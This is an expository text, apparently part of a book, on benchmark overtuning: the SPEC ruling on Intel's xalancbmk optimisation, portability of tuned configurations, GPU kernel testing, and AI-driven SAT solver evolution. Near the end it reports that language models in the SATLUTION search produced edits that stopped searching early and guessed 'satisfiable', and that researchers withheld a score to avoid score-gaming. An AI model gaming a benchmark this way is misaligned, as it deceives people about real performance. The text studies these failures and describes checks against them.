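Feedback-directed optimisation, also called profile-guided compilation, starts with a trial run. The compiler records, for instance, which way each branch usually goes, then recompiles the program to make the common path fast. SPEC gives each program a training input for this purpose and a different, larger input for the timed run. If a branch usually goes one way in training but the other way in the timed run, the optimisation can make the program slower. The timed input therefore works like a held-out instance for that program, but a gain on it is no evidence that other programs would benefit.

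The rule restricts the runs that generate feedback, but not the experiments that a tester uses to choose flags, so a tester can try 1,000 sets of flags on the timed input and publish the best result. Some of the gain from this may be overtuning, although the tools reduce the effect of luck by taking the median of three runs or the slower of two. A peak score is best read as the speed of these programs on these inputs after careful tuning.

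### The 2024 ruling on Intel's compiler

In February 2024 SPEC added a note to many published results from machines with Intel processors. ServeTheHome's *Over 2000 SPEC CPU 2017 Results Flagged for Compiler Optimization* (2024) put the number at over 2,000, and Tom's Hardware's *Industry group invalidates 2,600 official Intel CPU benchmarks* later put it above 2,600. SPEC had ruled that Intel's compiler used "a priori knowledge of the SPEC code and dataset" to speed up the benchmark program xalancbmk through a transformation with "narrow applicability". SPEC kept the old results in its database for historical reference but refused to publish any more that used this optimisation.

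Xalancbmk is a modified version of Xalan-C++, a program that converts XML documents into HTML and other formats. Its name is 523.xalancbmk_r in the throughput suite and 623.xalancbmk_s in the single-task suite. According to SPEC's *523.xalancbmk_r*, the modification removed a large part of the code that the benchmark never executes. The benchmark's input is one XML document and one stylesheet, a set of instructions for the conversion. A compiler developer therefore had a fixed program and a fixed, public input to study.

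Compiler versions 2022.0 to 2023.0 were affected, and most of the marked results came from Intel's Sapphire Rapids server chips. ServeTheHome's *Impact of Intel Compiler Optimizations on SPEC CPU2017 Example* compared one of these results with one from a newer, faster chip with the same number of cores, tested with a compiler that no longer had the optimisation. The newer chip was faster on nine of the ten programs but clearly slower on xalancbmk.

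Results for single tasks show a similar pattern. The table compares base times, in seconds, for a Dell server (SPEC, 2023; software from December 2022) and an xFusion server (SPEC, 2026; software from April 2026).

| Program | Dell, 2022 software | xFusion, 2026 software |
|---|---|---|
| perlbench | 189 | 166 |
| gcc | 339 | 330 |
| mcf | 217 | 192 |
| omnetpp | 135 | 133 |
| xalancbmk | 49.1 | 97.9 |

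On the first four programs, the newer server took about 7% less time on average. At that rate it would have finished xalancbmk in about 46 seconds, but it took 98. This suggests the optimisation made xalancbmk about 2.1 times as fast, which would raise the overall score by a factor of 2.1^(1/10), or about 8%.

The same calculation gives a smaller effect for throughput. SPEC (2023) reports a result for a Cisco server, also with software from December 2022, and SPEC (2024) reports one for an xFusion server with software from a year later. The Cisco server scored 1.7 to 2.0 times as high as the xFusion server on those four programs and 2.6 times as high on xalancbmk. This implies a speedup of about 1.45 times for xalancbmk and an increase of 4% in the overall score.

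These estimates are rough, because the chips differ and other parts of the software changed too, but they are close to those of the news site Phoronix. TechRadar's *SPEC invalidates thousands of benchmark results* gives Phoronix's figures as 9% for single tasks and 4% for throughput. A few per cent can decide which of two competing servers looks faster. Intel told TechRadar, "We respect the SPEC committee decision", and added that its focus was performance on customers' real workloads.

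Several headlines described the results as invalidated, and Tom's Hardware wrote that the optimisation was essentially cheating. SPEC was more restrained in its note and didn't accuse Intel of producing wrong answers. The server makers who submitted the results had used a compiler that anyone could get from Intel. SPEC also didn't describe the transformation, so readers can't judge how narrow it was. ServeTheHome noticed that the notes appeared only after Intel had removed the optimisation from its compiler.

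### Why correct output was not enough

A compiler transformation can be correct for every input and still be useful for only one. Suppose a program looks up names in a long table, and the benchmark's document makes it look up the same name thousands of times in a row. The compiler's developers notice this and add a transformation that recognises this lookup routine and makes it save its last result, which it reuses if the name hasn't changed. The program still gives the right result for every document. It skips almost every search on the benchmark document, but on a document with varied names it does an extra check each time and gains nothing.

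A buyer uses the benchmark score to predict how fast other programs will run. Here that prediction would be wrong, even though the benchmark's answers and times were right. Only running programs that SPEC didn't run can reveal the error.

One test would be to give the same program new documents. Researchers at the University of Alberta wrote extra inputs for SPEC's programs, and *The 523.xalancbmk_r Benchmark (June 2016 Development Kit)* describes some for xalancbmk, including randomly generated lists of names and addresses. Someone with an affected compiler could run the program on these inputs with the transformation on and off. If the gain disappeared, it depended on SPEC's document. A gain that remained might still depend on SPEC's code, which could be checked by trying other programs that process XML.

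### matrix300 and the limits of a good optimisation

SPEC's first suite, from 1989, had a similar problem with a different cause. One of its ten programs, matrix300, did little except multiply 300 × 300 matrices. Compilers began splitting the loops into tiles, as described above, which greatly reduced fetches from memory. Vendors could raise their matrix300 score by a factor of five or more with KAP, a tool that rewrites source code before compilation. With ten programs, a fivefold gain on one multiplies the overall score by 5^(1/10), an increase of about 17%.

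*The Difficulty with Kernel Benchmarks* describes the effect on an IBM Powerstation 550 workstation. An improved compiler applied tiling to matrix300 and to nasa7, another small numerical program, using special flags for only those two. SPEC's current rules would allow those flags only in a peak score.

Tiling is one of the most useful optimisations for numerical programs. Mashey (1995), in *gcc as benchmark?*, wrote that benchmarks lose their value either through compiler writers' frenzied efforts to crack them or through natural improvements in compilers, and he put matrix300 in the second group. The overall score was misleading because matrix multiplication made up a tenth of the suite but a far smaller share of what most users ran. SPEC dropped matrix300 from its next suite, in 1992, but did not ban tiling.

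The two cases called for different remedies. Removing matrix300 left a good optimisation in place and stopped it from inflating the score. Simply dropping xalancbmk would have left thousands of misleading scores unmarked, and a compiler maker could have tuned its compiler to another program in the same way.

### The 2026 rules

SPEC (2026) released CPU 2026 on 5 May, with 52 benchmarks in four suites. Xalancbmk is not among them. SPEC planned to stop accepting results for the 2017 version on its website six months after the release. The new integer suites have 13 and 14 programs, so doubling the speed of one program raises the score by about 5% instead of 7%.

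The SPEC rules for the new version also ban "benchmark specials", meaning optimisations tuned so narrowly to a SPEC benchmark that they don't reasonably apply to independently written, real-world code. The 2017 rules mentioned benchmark specials in passing and noted that they were hard to distinguish from acceptable optimisations, but the new rules provide tests for doing so.

An optimisation counts as a special if any of the following is true:

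- It recognises the benchmark from SPEC-specific information such as a name or file path.
- The compiler contains part of the benchmark's source code, input or output.
- It depends on information that someone could have obtained only from a SPEC benchmark before compiling.

Trying out flags on the benchmarks, which SPEC calls "flag mining", does not count as using such information.

A compiler's maker can defend an optimisation by showing that it speeds up at least one piece of independently written, real-world code by more than 1.75%. The comparison uses the median of ten runs with the optimisation on and the median of ten with it off. If the evidence is mixed or inconclusive, the committee considers less exact signs, such as whether the optimisation's conditions would ever arise in a real program, whether it helps several very different pieces of code, and whether any fixed numbers in it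 would also be nearly optimal elsewhere. Acceptance into a community compiler also counts in its favour.

Intel's transformation would probably fail the third condition, because SPEC found that it relied on prior knowledge of the benchmark's code and data. But if Intel could show a 2% gain on one independent program, the evidence would conflict and the committee would have to weigh it.

The 1.75% threshold is easier to meet than it looks. SPEC defines a piece of code as a whole program or any portion of one. If the portion takes 2% of a program's runtime, speeding it up by 1.75% saves about 0.03% of the total. The test also doesn't compare this gain with the benchmark's, so an optimisation that doubles a benchmark's speed and makes one other piece of code 1.8% faster can pass.

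A company can also get a false pass by trying an optimisation on many pieces of code and submitting one that happens to show a gain. Suppose individual run times are normally distributed and vary by 1%. A useless optimisation then has about a one in 2,000 chance of showing a gain above 1.75%. If the company tried it on 1,000 pieces of code, the chance that at least one would pass is roughly one in three. SPEC can ask for the source code, build scripts and inputs behind a demonstration, so it could repeat the measurement and catch this. Requiring the company to report how many pieces of code it tried would also help.

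### Who decides how wide a class is

Under the 2017 rules, the vendor names the class of programs for which it recommends an optimisation, and the tester must be able to make a credible public claim that real applications may benefit. The SPEC CPU committee decides disputes. Its members include Intel, AMD, Arm, Nvidia, IBM, Dell and HPE.

Competitors can find each other's tricks and have a reason to report them, but they may be reluctant to set a strict standard that their own compilers would fail. SPEC has no independent auditor and relies on peer review and reproducible results. The companies on the committee help prepare the suite, so its programs are not held out from their compiler teams. The numerical threshold and the requirement for independent code at least give outsiders definite criteria for checking a decision.

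SPEC judges how widely an optimisation applies by the kinds of code it helps, not by how many people use that code. This matters for popular programs such as the Python interpreter and the SQLite database, which run on a great many machines and have versions in CPU 2026. An optimisation that helped only the Python interpreter could save more computing time than one that helped a hundred obscure programs, yet it might have trouble passing SPEC's tests. The committee could reasonably reply that the score is meant to predict the speed of programs outside the suite, and this optimisation would still distort that prediction.

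A narrow optimisation can be legitimate when the claim made for it is equally narrow, as with the solver tuned for one hospital's rosters. A publisher that converts documents with Xalan all day would benefit from a compiler that doubles its speed, and Intel could have offered the transformation openly for that purpose. The publisher would need to time it on its own documents, because a gain that depends on SPEC's document may not appear on any other. SPEC advises buyers that the ideal test is their own application with their own workload. However, the same speedup would mislead a buyer who has never used Xalan if it were included in an overall SPEC score.

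## Testing tuned inputs on other machines, versions and solvers

Running other programs shows whether a compiler optimisation fits only one benchmark, and running new formulas shows whether a tuned configuration did well only by luck. Both tests still use the same answer-checking code and the same clock as the tuning runs, so if either is faulty, the false gain appears in the test runs too. Exposing it usually requires changing the checking or timing procedure.

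### What each test varies

The cost of a run so far was c(θ, π), which depends on the configuration θ and the instance π. That notation takes everything else as fixed. Writing the cost as

c(θ, π, p)

makes the rest visible. Here p is the procedure: the solver and its version, the checker, the harness and the machine. The tuner looks for a θ with a low average cost on the tuning instances under one procedure, p₀. The usual test replaces the tuning instances with new ones and keeps p₀.

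Suppose a tuned configuration appears to save 60 seconds per formula. Of these, 20 seconds are real, 25 come from luck with the tuning formulas, and 15 appear because this configuration makes the clock stop early. The measured saving then depends on what the test changes:

| | Original clock | Independent clock |
|---|---|---|
| Tuning formulas | 60 seconds | 45 seconds |
| New formulas | 35 seconds | 20 seconds |

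Measuring the real saving requires both new formulas and an independent clock. New formulas remove the effect of luck, but however many are used, the 15 false seconds remain unless an independent clock times the runs.

The next table applies the same idea to the main kinds of test. For a randomised solver, the random seed counts as part of π.

| Test | θ | π | p | What it can reveal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
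| New instances or seeds | same | new | same | overtuning |
| Independent checker or clock | same | same | new | wrong answers, false times |
| Another machine or solver version | same | same | new | a gain that depends on the old one |
| Tuning again on another machine or version | new | same | new | whether the tuner works there too |

Retuning inputs for another machine, version or solver produces a different configuration, so the results provide little information about the original one. In published experiments, researchers sometimes confuse retuning with testing the original configuration unchanged.

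The Glucose case isolates the effect of p. Eggensperger and colleagues scored the same configurations on the same unseen formulas with and without checking the answers, and only the score with checking revealed the bug. Testing on more unseen formulas without checking the answers would not have revealed it.

An independent checker still needs instances that trigger the bug, and it caught the one in Glucose because some of the test formulas did. Unusual new instances can also reveal a weak check even when nothing else changes. For example, negative inputs exposed the GPU kernel that returned its input unchanged.

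### Three SAT solvers on two clusters

People often tune on rented or shared computers and then use the result on other machines. Eggensperger and colleagues mention a preliminary study from 2014 in which configurations tuned in the cloud also did well elsewhere. But many SAT solvers are closely adapted to the processor's cache, so their speed can depend on the machine.

To measure this, the researchers tuned three solvers on Amazon's cloud and again on a cluster at the University of Freiburg. The Amazon machines had 2.4 GHz Intel processors with 30 MB of shared cache, and the Freiburg machines had 2.6 GHz Intel processors with 20 MB. Both ran the same version of Linux with the same memory limit, and each solver's program file included its own libraries, so library versions could not differ. The formulas came from a generator of random circuits. On each system, the researchers ran the tuner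 SMAC 12 times per solver, picked the configuration with the best training score and tested it there. The table shows the PAR-10 scores, where lower is better.

| Solver | Tuned and tested on Amazon | Tuned and tested in Freiburg |
|---|---|---|
| Minisat-HACK-999ED | 187 | 205 |
| Clasp | 215 | 193 |
| Lingeling | 231 | 208 |

Only scores in the same column are comparable. Someone who ran the experiment on Amazon would choose Minisat-HACK-999ED, but in Freiburg they would choose Clasp.

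On their own, these figures are weak evidence that the machine caused the change. The columns differ in configuration as well as machine, and each configuration is the best of 12 runs, which can vary a lot from one experiment to the next. Eggensperger and colleagues warn that a rerun might give different numbers, and they could not afford to repeat the Amazon experiment. The Freiburg scores are also close together, with 12 seconds between first and second place. If a test set had 300 formulas and a cutoff of 300 seconds, one formula that took 299 seconds on one machine and timed out on the other would change the PAR-10 score by 9 seconds.

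The researchers therefore took the configurations tuned on Amazon and ran them unchanged in Freiburg. Minisat-HACK-999ED, the winner on Amazon, did worse there than Clasp and Lingeling. This is better evidence, because θ and π stayed the same and only the machine changed. The test covered three configurations on one kind of formula, so it shows that a ranking can change between two ordinary Intel servers, but not how often this happens.

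Eggensperger and colleagues recommend running a variety of configurations on both the tuning machine and the target machine, where the real work will be done. If the configurations rank in nearly the same order on both, tuning on the cheaper machine is reasonable. Otherwise, the user should tune on the target machine or at least make the final choice there.

### Algorithms tuned for one chip

Differences between chips of different designs can be much larger. *Discovering faster matrix multiplication algorithms with reinforcement learning* (Fawzi, Balog and colleagues, 2022) describes a case in which the answers are certain to be right. The paper's system, AlphaTensor, searches for ways to multiply matrices. The obvious method for two 4 × 4 matrices needs 64 multiplications, and Volker Strassen's method, applied twice, needs 49. The entries can themselves be large blocks of numbers, so the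 same method works for much bigger matrices.

AlphaTensor searches for matrix multiplication algorithms by playing a game. It starts from a three-dimensional array that represents matrix multiplication and subtracts one simple term per move. If it reaches an array of zeros, its moves form a correct algorithm, and each move corresponds to one multiplication. To find algorithms that run fast on a particular chip, the researchers added a reward at the end of each successful game for a short measured runtime. They did this separately for an Nvidia V100 GPU and for Google's TPU v2, a chip designed for machine learning, using matrices with 8,192 rows and columns.

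The resulting algorithms were faster than Strassen's method on the chip they were tuned for, although they needed as many multiplications and more additions. The compiler could combine their additions more efficiently, so the speedup depended on the compiler as well as the chip. The speedup carried over to larger matrices than those used in tuning. But when Fawzi and colleagues ran each algorithm on both chips, each did less well on the chip it was not tuned for.

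Every algorithm that completes the game is correct in exact arithmetic, so wrong answers cannot explain the loss. On a real chip, however, two correct algorithms can round differently, and Fawzi and colleagues did not optimise for numerical stability. A user who needs accurate results would have to test for stability separately.

### How much speed survives the move

In *GPU Goldmines*, Sharma, Levine and colleagues (2026) measured the loss more systematically. They used WebGPU, which lets a web page run code on almost any GPU. In their main test, they ran all 1,737 valid configurations of a matrix-multiplication kernel on four GPUs, from Nvidia, AMD, Intel and Apple, for 12 matrix sizes that occur in language models. They checked each configuration's output against a reference before timing it.

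Trying everything meant that they knew the best configuration for each GPU and size. They could then take the best configuration for one GPU, run it on another, and divide its speed by the best speed possible there:

performance kept = speed of the imported configuration / speed of the best local configuration.

A kernel that keeps 77% of the best local kernel's speed takes about 1.3 times as long to run, and one that keeps 40% takes 2.5 times as long.

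| What changed after tuning | Kernel | Average performance kept |
|---|---|---|
| GPU | Matrix multiplication, all sizes | 77% |
| GPU | Matrix multiplication, 32 rows | 72% |
| GPU | Matrix multiplication, 64 rows | 68% |
| GPU | Matrix multiplication, 4,096 rows | 89% |
| GPU | Attention, a step in language models | 89% |
| GPU | Matrix times vector | 95% |
| Browser or its settings, same GPU | Matrix multiplication, all sizes | 70% |

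The worst single case was 40%, when a configuration suited to Apple's M2 ran on Nvidia's RTX 5080. Multiplying a matrix by a vector lost little because its speed depends mostly on how fast the chip reads memory, and the tuned kernels already reached at least 80% of that limit. The attention figure may look better than it should because that kernel had only 32 possible configurations.

The browser result is the most surprising because the GPU stayed the same. Sharma and colleagues used Firefox and two versions of Chrome, with and without a security check that stops a program from reading outside its own memory. A tuned kernel lost 26% or 30% of its possible speed when that check was switched on or off, depending on the direction. Specifying only the GPU therefore makes a claim about tuned speed too broad.

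These percentages compare a kernel with the best possible one, not with the default, so a configuration that keeps only 77% of the best performance may still be much faster than an untuned one.

Other studies found larger losses. *GPU Performance Portability needs Autotuning* (2025) swapped the best configurations between an AMD MI250 and an Nvidia A100, and performance fell by at least 20% and by up to a factor of ten. *A Few Fit Most* (2025) reports that the tuned default in CLBlast, a matrix library, reaches less than 15% of the best speed for some input sizes on the Mali-G71, a phone GPU. Tuning by hand has the same effect. In *Portable to Efficient* (2026), automatic tuning beat experts' settings for a matrix algorithm on all of the seven GPUs except Nvidia's A4000. The paper says this is expected of a library whose developers optimised it mainly for one architecture.

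One remedy is to tune for several machines at once. For each matrix size, Sharma and colleagues picked the configuration with the best average across their four GPUs, and these configurations averaged 90% of the best speed. Picking the configuration with the best worst case instead gave an average of 88% and never less than 70%. But they chose and scored these configurations on the same four GPUs, so the results may be too optimistic for a fifth. Showing that a configuration is portable requires testing it on machines that weren't used to choose it.

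In another experiment, Sharma and colleagues tuned again on two unfamiliar chips. A search that began with six configurations stored from the original GPUs found its best result after about 22 trials on average, compared with 29 for a search from scratch. A configuration can therefore be a useful starting point for tuning on a new machine even if it is no longer the best one there.

### After an upgrade

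Software changes more often than hardware, and an upgrade changes p even when the user leaves the configuration alone. Google's MLGO project offers some of the best evidence on how well a tuned compiler performs after such changes. In *MLGO*, Trofin, Lin and colleagues (2021) trained a small neural network to make programs smaller by deciding when the compiler LLVM should replace a function call with a copy of the function's body. The network bases each decision on 11 numbers, such as how many constants the call passes to the function.

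They trained three versions of this policy on one internal search application with more than 28,000 code modules. On that application, the policies produced code 3.7% to 5.9% smaller than LLVM's own minimum-size setting, -Oz, did. The same policies, unchanged, also made code smaller on programs they had not been trained on, including three other internal applications, the compiler Clang and the SPEC 2006 benchmarks.

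Four months later, the researchers applied the same policies to newer versions of the applications, with a newer LLVM. The gains over -Oz had shrunk somewhat in places but were still worthwhile. This supports using such a policy for months without retraining, which was one of the project's aims. The test doesn't show why the gains shrank, because the programs and the compiler had both changed. The -Oz baseline also came from the newer LLVM and may have improved. Compiling the old and new programs with both the old and new compilers would separate these effects.

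An outdated policy of this kind cannot easily make a compiled program wrong, because it only recommends whether to copy a function. LLVM's ordinary code makes the change, and Trofin and colleagues deliberately kept that code separate from the policy. An upgrade can still make the policy less useful.

Trofin and colleagues decided against tuning LLVM's parameters because, in their experience, a set of values does not carry over well from one program to another. A learned policy can respond to each function call instead of applying the same fixed threshold to all of them. This explanation is plausible, but they did not compare tuned parameters with the learned policy after the upgrade.

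*GRACE* (2025) also covers two versions of LLVM. Its system stores 100 sequences of compiler passes and picks the best one for each new program. On average, it reduced the number of instructions by about 10% relative to -Oz on both LLVM 10 and LLVM 18. On one group of programs, however, the reduction was 7.1% with LLVM 10 and 2.7% with LLVM 18, possibly because -Oz was better in the newer version. The paper presents this as a test of whether the method works on more than one version. It is weaker evidence that a particular sequence tuned on LLVM 10 would still help after an upgrade.

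Direct measurements of how an upgrade affects a tuned configuration are hard to find for SAT and integer-programming solvers, though there are good reasons to expect some change. Amrollahi and colleagues point out that changes to a solver, as well as to its input, can make its runtime unstable. After an upgrade, some formulas will become slower and others faster even if the tuned settings suit the new version as well as the old. A few slow cases are therefore weak evidence that the settings no longer suit the solver, and a fair test needs many formulas and several seeds.

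The default configuration also needs to be rerun. Suppose the old version takes 100 seconds with its defaults and 50 when tuned, and the new version takes 60 and 48. The speedup from tuning has fallen from 2 to 1.25 because the developers have built some of the improvement into the new defaults, but the tuned solver is faster than before.

Users can retune a system when there are signs that its tuning is out of date, rather than on a schedule. *Enhancing Deployment-Time Predictive Model Robustness for Code Analysis and Optimization* (2025) describes Prom, a tool that flags programs for which a model has probably predicted poor compiler settings. The compiler can then search for better settings for those programs alone. Adding up to 5% of the flagged programs to the training data made the models markedly more reliable. This approach saves work, but it depends on Prom flagging the right programs.

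### Testing a kernel inside a complete system

Kernel benchmarks usually test the correctness and speed of one kernel at a time. *RealisticTritonBench* puts each generated kernel into the software that would use it. Its 31 tasks come from changes accepted into PyTorch and into vLLM and SGLang, two systems that run language models. The tasks involve writing kernels in Triton, a language for GPU code. Some require a new kernel, and others require repairing, extending or speeding up an existing one.

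Each kernel goes through up to three tests. Unit tests compare its results with the expected ones. An accuracy test runs a complete language model with the new kernel and checks whether the model still does as well on a standard set of problems. A speed test uses a separate program to send requests to the model and measure how long it takes to produce the first piece of text and each later piece. To succeed, a kernel must do as well on the unit tests as the developers' own code, preserve the model's accuracy and reach at least 98% of the original speed on both measures.

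Four language models, one tested both with and without extended reasoning, made 155 attempts. Of these, 67 passed every unit test, but only 29 succeeded overall. Of the kernels tested for their effect on accuracy, an average of 47.65% across the models left it intact.

One failure shows why the unit tests missed so much. A kernel split a long sum into parts that the GPU computed at the same time, then added the parts in whatever order they finished, which changed the rounding. It also rounded some partial results differently from the original. The errors were small enough to pass every unit test, but they built up over dozens of layers and thousands of steps until the model solved fewer maths problems. Tightening the unit tests' tolerance would not be an easy fix, because the acceptable error depends on which model uses the kernel and for how long. The kernel failed a test closer to its real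 use, but nothing here suggests gaming.

The same design should defeat most of the timing tricks described earlier. The timing program runs separately, so the kernel cannot tamper with it. It also waits for the final response, so work hidden on another stream either counts towards the time or leaves the answer wrong. Reusing a stored result soon causes errors because the inputs keep changing. *RealisticTritonBench* argues this from how the test works and gives an example, but does not count how many tricks the test caught.

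Testing a whole system makes small gains hard to measure. If a kernel accounts for a share f of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole system becomes

1 / (1 − f + f/s)

times as fast. With f = 5% and s = 2, that is 1.026, and repeated measurements in this benchmark already varied by about 1%. The requirement of 98% of the original speed is also lenient for such a kernel. It could take 40% longer than the original and still pass, because the system as a whole would take only 2% longer. Passing therefore shows that a kernel does no noticeable harm in use. A claim that the kernel itself is twice as fast still needs a careful measurement of the kernel alone.

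### Checking one solver with others

SMT-COMP uses other solvers to check answers in one of its tracks. Solvers there receive a contradictory set of conditions and must find a smaller subset that is still contradictory, called an unsatisfiable core. In the set x < 3, x > 5 and y = 2, the first two conditions are a core. The score is the number of conditions left out, so without a check a solver could score higher by wrongly returning x < 3 alone.

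Under the 2026 rules by Winterer and colleagues, the organisers give each core to a selection of main-track solvers that made no errors on that group of problems. They accept the core if more of these solvers answer "unsatisfiable" than "satisfiable". If none answers "unsatisfiable", the core remains unconfirmed. In another track, solvers must supply values for the variables in satisfiable problems, and a separate program, Dolmen, checks that the values meet every condition.

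A vote among solvers is weaker than a proof. As with two proof checkers, it helps most when the solvers' errors are independent, because solvers that share faulty code can all give the same wrong answer. SMT-COMP accepts solvers that extend another team's solver, and these may inherit its bugs.

A second solver can also be used to test a tuned encoding. Suppose a tuner rewrites a scheduling problem and one SAT solver then solves it ten times as fast. If a different SAT solver also speeds up, the new encoding probably makes the problem easier in some general way. If it doesn't, the encoding probably suits the way the first solver works, which is no drawback for a company that uses only that solver. Even if the two solvers agree, the encoding may describe the wrong problem, so any schedule they find still needs checking against the original rules.

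### What a lost speedup means

Good tuning often depends on the chip, so a gain that disappears on another chip doesn't prove gaming. Suppose a program multiplies large matrices in square tiles and needs three tiles in the cache at once. With 8 bytes per number, three tiles of b × b numbers take up 24b² bytes. The largest tiles that fit have b = 52 on a chip with a 64-kilobyte cache and b = 36 on a chip with a 32-kilobyte cache. A tuner on the first chip may sensibly choose 52. On the second chip, those tiles need about twice the available space, so the processor has to keep fetching data from slower memory. The answers and timings are correct on both chips. The tuner did what its user wanted, and the result would be misleading only if someone claimed that the setting works everywhere.

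A gain that persists on a new machine does not prove that the tuning was sound, because timing tricks and exploits of solver bugs usually work there too. Switching machines tests the harness and the checker only if they change too.

Changing one part at a time makes it easier to find out why a gain disappears. If the gain disappears on the original machine when only the clock changes, one of the two clocks was wrong. If an independent clock and checker confirm the gain on the original machine, but it disappears on a new one, the configuration probably suited the original machine.

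Some results need testing on other machines even if nobody suspects a trick. *GRACE* reports that, compared with LLVM's -O3 setting, its pass sequences made 26 test programs 2.7 times as fast on average on an Intel processor and 1.1 times as fast on an AMD processor. Eight programs account for most of the difference. Without them, the averages are about 1.27 on Intel and 1.11 on AMD. The most extreme, an encryption program, became 50 times as fast on Intel and 1.001 times as fast on AMD. On a different set of 29 programs, AMD gained more than Intel.

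The paper treats these differences as normal variation between programs and hardware, which is a reasonable explanation for the gap between 1.27 and 1.11. But a 50-fold gain from choosing and ordering compiler passes is so large that, before crediting the sequence, it would be worth comparing the program's output on the two machines and checking whether the -O3 version was unusually slow on the Intel machine.

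### Which tests a claim needs

The right tests depend on what someone claims about a tuned result. Every claim depends on correct answers and accurate times, so the tests in the first row of the table apply to every row. Each comparison should include the default configuration, run under the same conditions.

| Claim | Tests it must pass |
|---|---|
| The tuned input is faster on these instances and this machine | A checker and a clock that the tuner never had access to; new seeds if the solver is randomised |
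| It will be faster on future instances of the same kind | Held-out instances, run on the same machine |
| It will be faster on harder instances | Held-out instances of that difficulty, with a realistic time limit |
| It is faster on other machines | The same configuration, unchanged, on machines that played no part in tuning or selection |
| It will still be faster after an upgrade | The same configuration on the new version, against the new version's defaults, with many instances and several seeds |
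| A new encoding makes the problem easier for solvers in general | Several independently written solvers, with answers checked against the original problem |
| A faster kernel improves the whole system | Timing from outside the system, and a check on the quality of its final output |
| The tuning method works on other machines or versions | Tuning again on each one, followed by held-out instances there |

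## Solver heuristics written or tuned by AI, and how competitions judge them

Language models now search over the code of SAT solvers as well as their parameters. They can rewrite, for example, the rule for choosing the next variable or the way the solver stores clauses. The code then becomes the configuration θ. The formulas, the machine, the time limit, the checker and the scoring rule stay fixed, and any held-out test has to come from these fixed parts.

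Keeping risky parameters out of the configuration space is a much weaker safeguard when a model can edit the code, because code has no list of settings to remove them from. Written instructions to the model help, but only checks on the program's answers can enforce them.

### How SATLUTION rewrote a SAT solver

Yu, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Code Evolution Meets NP-Completeness*, describe SATLUTION, a system in which language models edit a complete SAT solver with hundreds of files. The models started from the code of five solvers from the 2024 SAT Competition. Four of these carry the name of Kissat, the solver that won that year's main track. Each cycle of the search had six steps:

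1. A planning model studied the earlier results and proposed changes to the solver.
2. A coding model made the changes and compiled the program.
3. The new solver ran on 115 easy formulas, which exposed crashes and obvious errors.
4. It then ran on harder formulas with known answers. Separate code checked every satisfying assignment and every proof, and a single failure ended the cycle.
5. If the solver passed, a cluster of 800 machines ran it on all 400 formulas from the 2024 competition, with the usual limit of 5,000 seconds.
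6. The models received the results and added rules against any new kind of mistake.

The researchers wrote the checking and scoring code by hand before the search began. Over 70 cycles, the search produced 11 versions of the solver that crashed on some formulas, four that failed the checks on answers or proofs, and nine that were much slower than before.

The starting instructions also mattered. They banned optimising for individual formulas and predicting an answer without proving it. In an early trial without these instructions, seven of 20 cycles failed and eight made the solver much worse. Some edits made the solver stop searching early and guess that the formula was satisfiable.

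The choice of score also changed what the models worked on. At first they mainly tried to solve more formulas, and the solver improved most on unsatisfiable ones. Yu and colleagues withheld the PAR-2 score until after cycle 33 because they feared the models would find odd changes that improved the score without improving the solver in general. Once the feedback included PAR-2 and the number of formulas solved within several shorter limits, the models concentrated on solving satisfiable formulas faster.

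Shortening clauses during the search speeds up proofs that no solution exists but can slow the search for a solution. One useful change lets the new solver adjust how much of this it does as it runs. However, the researchers could not measure how much each change contributed, because the edits were too entangled.

The system was described as "autonomous", but it often struggled without human help. The researchers stepped in to deal with wrong answers and memory errors, and in the later stages they chose the broad strategy and left the programming to the models. The whole process cost less than $20,000, mostly for about 90,000 hours of processor time.

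### The test on the 2025 formulas

By about cycle 50, SATLUTION's solver was beating the 2025 competition winner on the 2024 formulas. But SATLUTION had used those formulas as feedback, whereas the models never received the 2025 formulas. The table compares the number of formulas solved, out of 400, with the official results in *The Results of SAT Competition 2025* (Codel, Fazekas and colleagues, 2025).

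| Solver | Solved on Yu and colleagues' machines | Solved in the official competition |
|---|---|---|
| SATLUTION, best three versions | 347, 345 and 344 | not ranked |
| AE-Kissat-MAB, the 2025 winner | 334 | 327 |
| Kissat-public, second place | 331 | 321 |

Only numbers in the same column are comparable. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference between the columns to hardware. Memory may also have mattered, since the official machines had only 30 GB and several runs crashed at 20 GB.

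SATLUTION's best version therefore solved 13 more formulas than the winner. If both solvers' results vary as much as Glucose 4.1's did in Biere and Heule's scrambling experiments, luck alone would give SATLUTION a lead this large about once in 55 comparisons. In a comparison planned in advance, that is fairly strong evidence that the lead is not just luck.

The evidence is weaker if the researchers used the 2025 results to choose the best versions. For example, picking the best of 20 equally good versions would add about eight formulas to the lead through luck, leaving a real advantage of about five. Three versions beat the winner, but they share most of their code, so this adds less support than it seems to. A clearer test would compare one version, chosen by its 2024 score, with the 2025 winner on several mildly scrambled copies of the 2025 formulas.

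More than half of the 2025 formulas existed before that year. Codel and colleagues list 184 new submissions, 116 older submissions that no competition had used, and 100 formulas from the Anniversary track. The developers of SATLUTION's five starting solvers may have tuned them on some of the older formulas. The 2025 winner probably had a similar advantage, since it also builds on Kissat. The older formulas therefore cast more doubt on the claim that SATLUTION can handle unfamiliar problems than on its lead over the winner.

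The new formulas may have put SATLUTION at a slight disadvantage, because competing teams supplied many of them and knew those formulas in advance, while SATLUTION had none of its own in the set. Separate scores for the 184 newly submitted formulas would be the most useful addition to these results.

### Solvers written for one family of formulas

*Discovering heuristics in a complex SAT solver with large language models* (Sun, Ye and colleagues, 2025) describes AutoModSAT, which writes a specialised solver for each set of formulas, whereas SATLUTION produced a general one. AutoModSAT starts from ModSAT, a solver that the researchers divided into separate functions so that a language model could change one without disturbing the rest. The model can rewrite seven of these functions, including the one that decides when to restart.

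The researchers used 11 sets of problems: seven families from the 2023 and 2024 competitions, three sets of generated puzzles, and 50 industrial formulas for comparing circuits. For each set, they asked the language model DeepSeek-V3 for new code 50 times and kept changes that improved the score. PAR-2 improved by an average of more than 40% over ModSAT and more than 30% over the leading solvers Kissat and CaDiCaL. A 40% improvement means the score fell from, say, 1,000 seconds to 600.

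Sun and colleagues also tuned the parameters of Kissat and CaDiCaL with SMAC, which makes the comparison fairer. AutoModSAT still had the best score on eight of the 11 sets. But SMAC could try only 50 configurations per solver, while tuners in other experiments try thousands. The result shows that rewriting code can beat a short parameter search, but a longer search might have narrowed the gap.

On Zamkeller, one of the puzzle sets, tuned Kissat performed far better than AutoModSAT. Most of its gain came from turning off two steps that simplify the formula. AutoModSAT could not find this improvement because its seven functions did not include the switches for those steps. A language model that writes code can therefore miss important improvements that a parameter tuner can find, because its search space may not include them.

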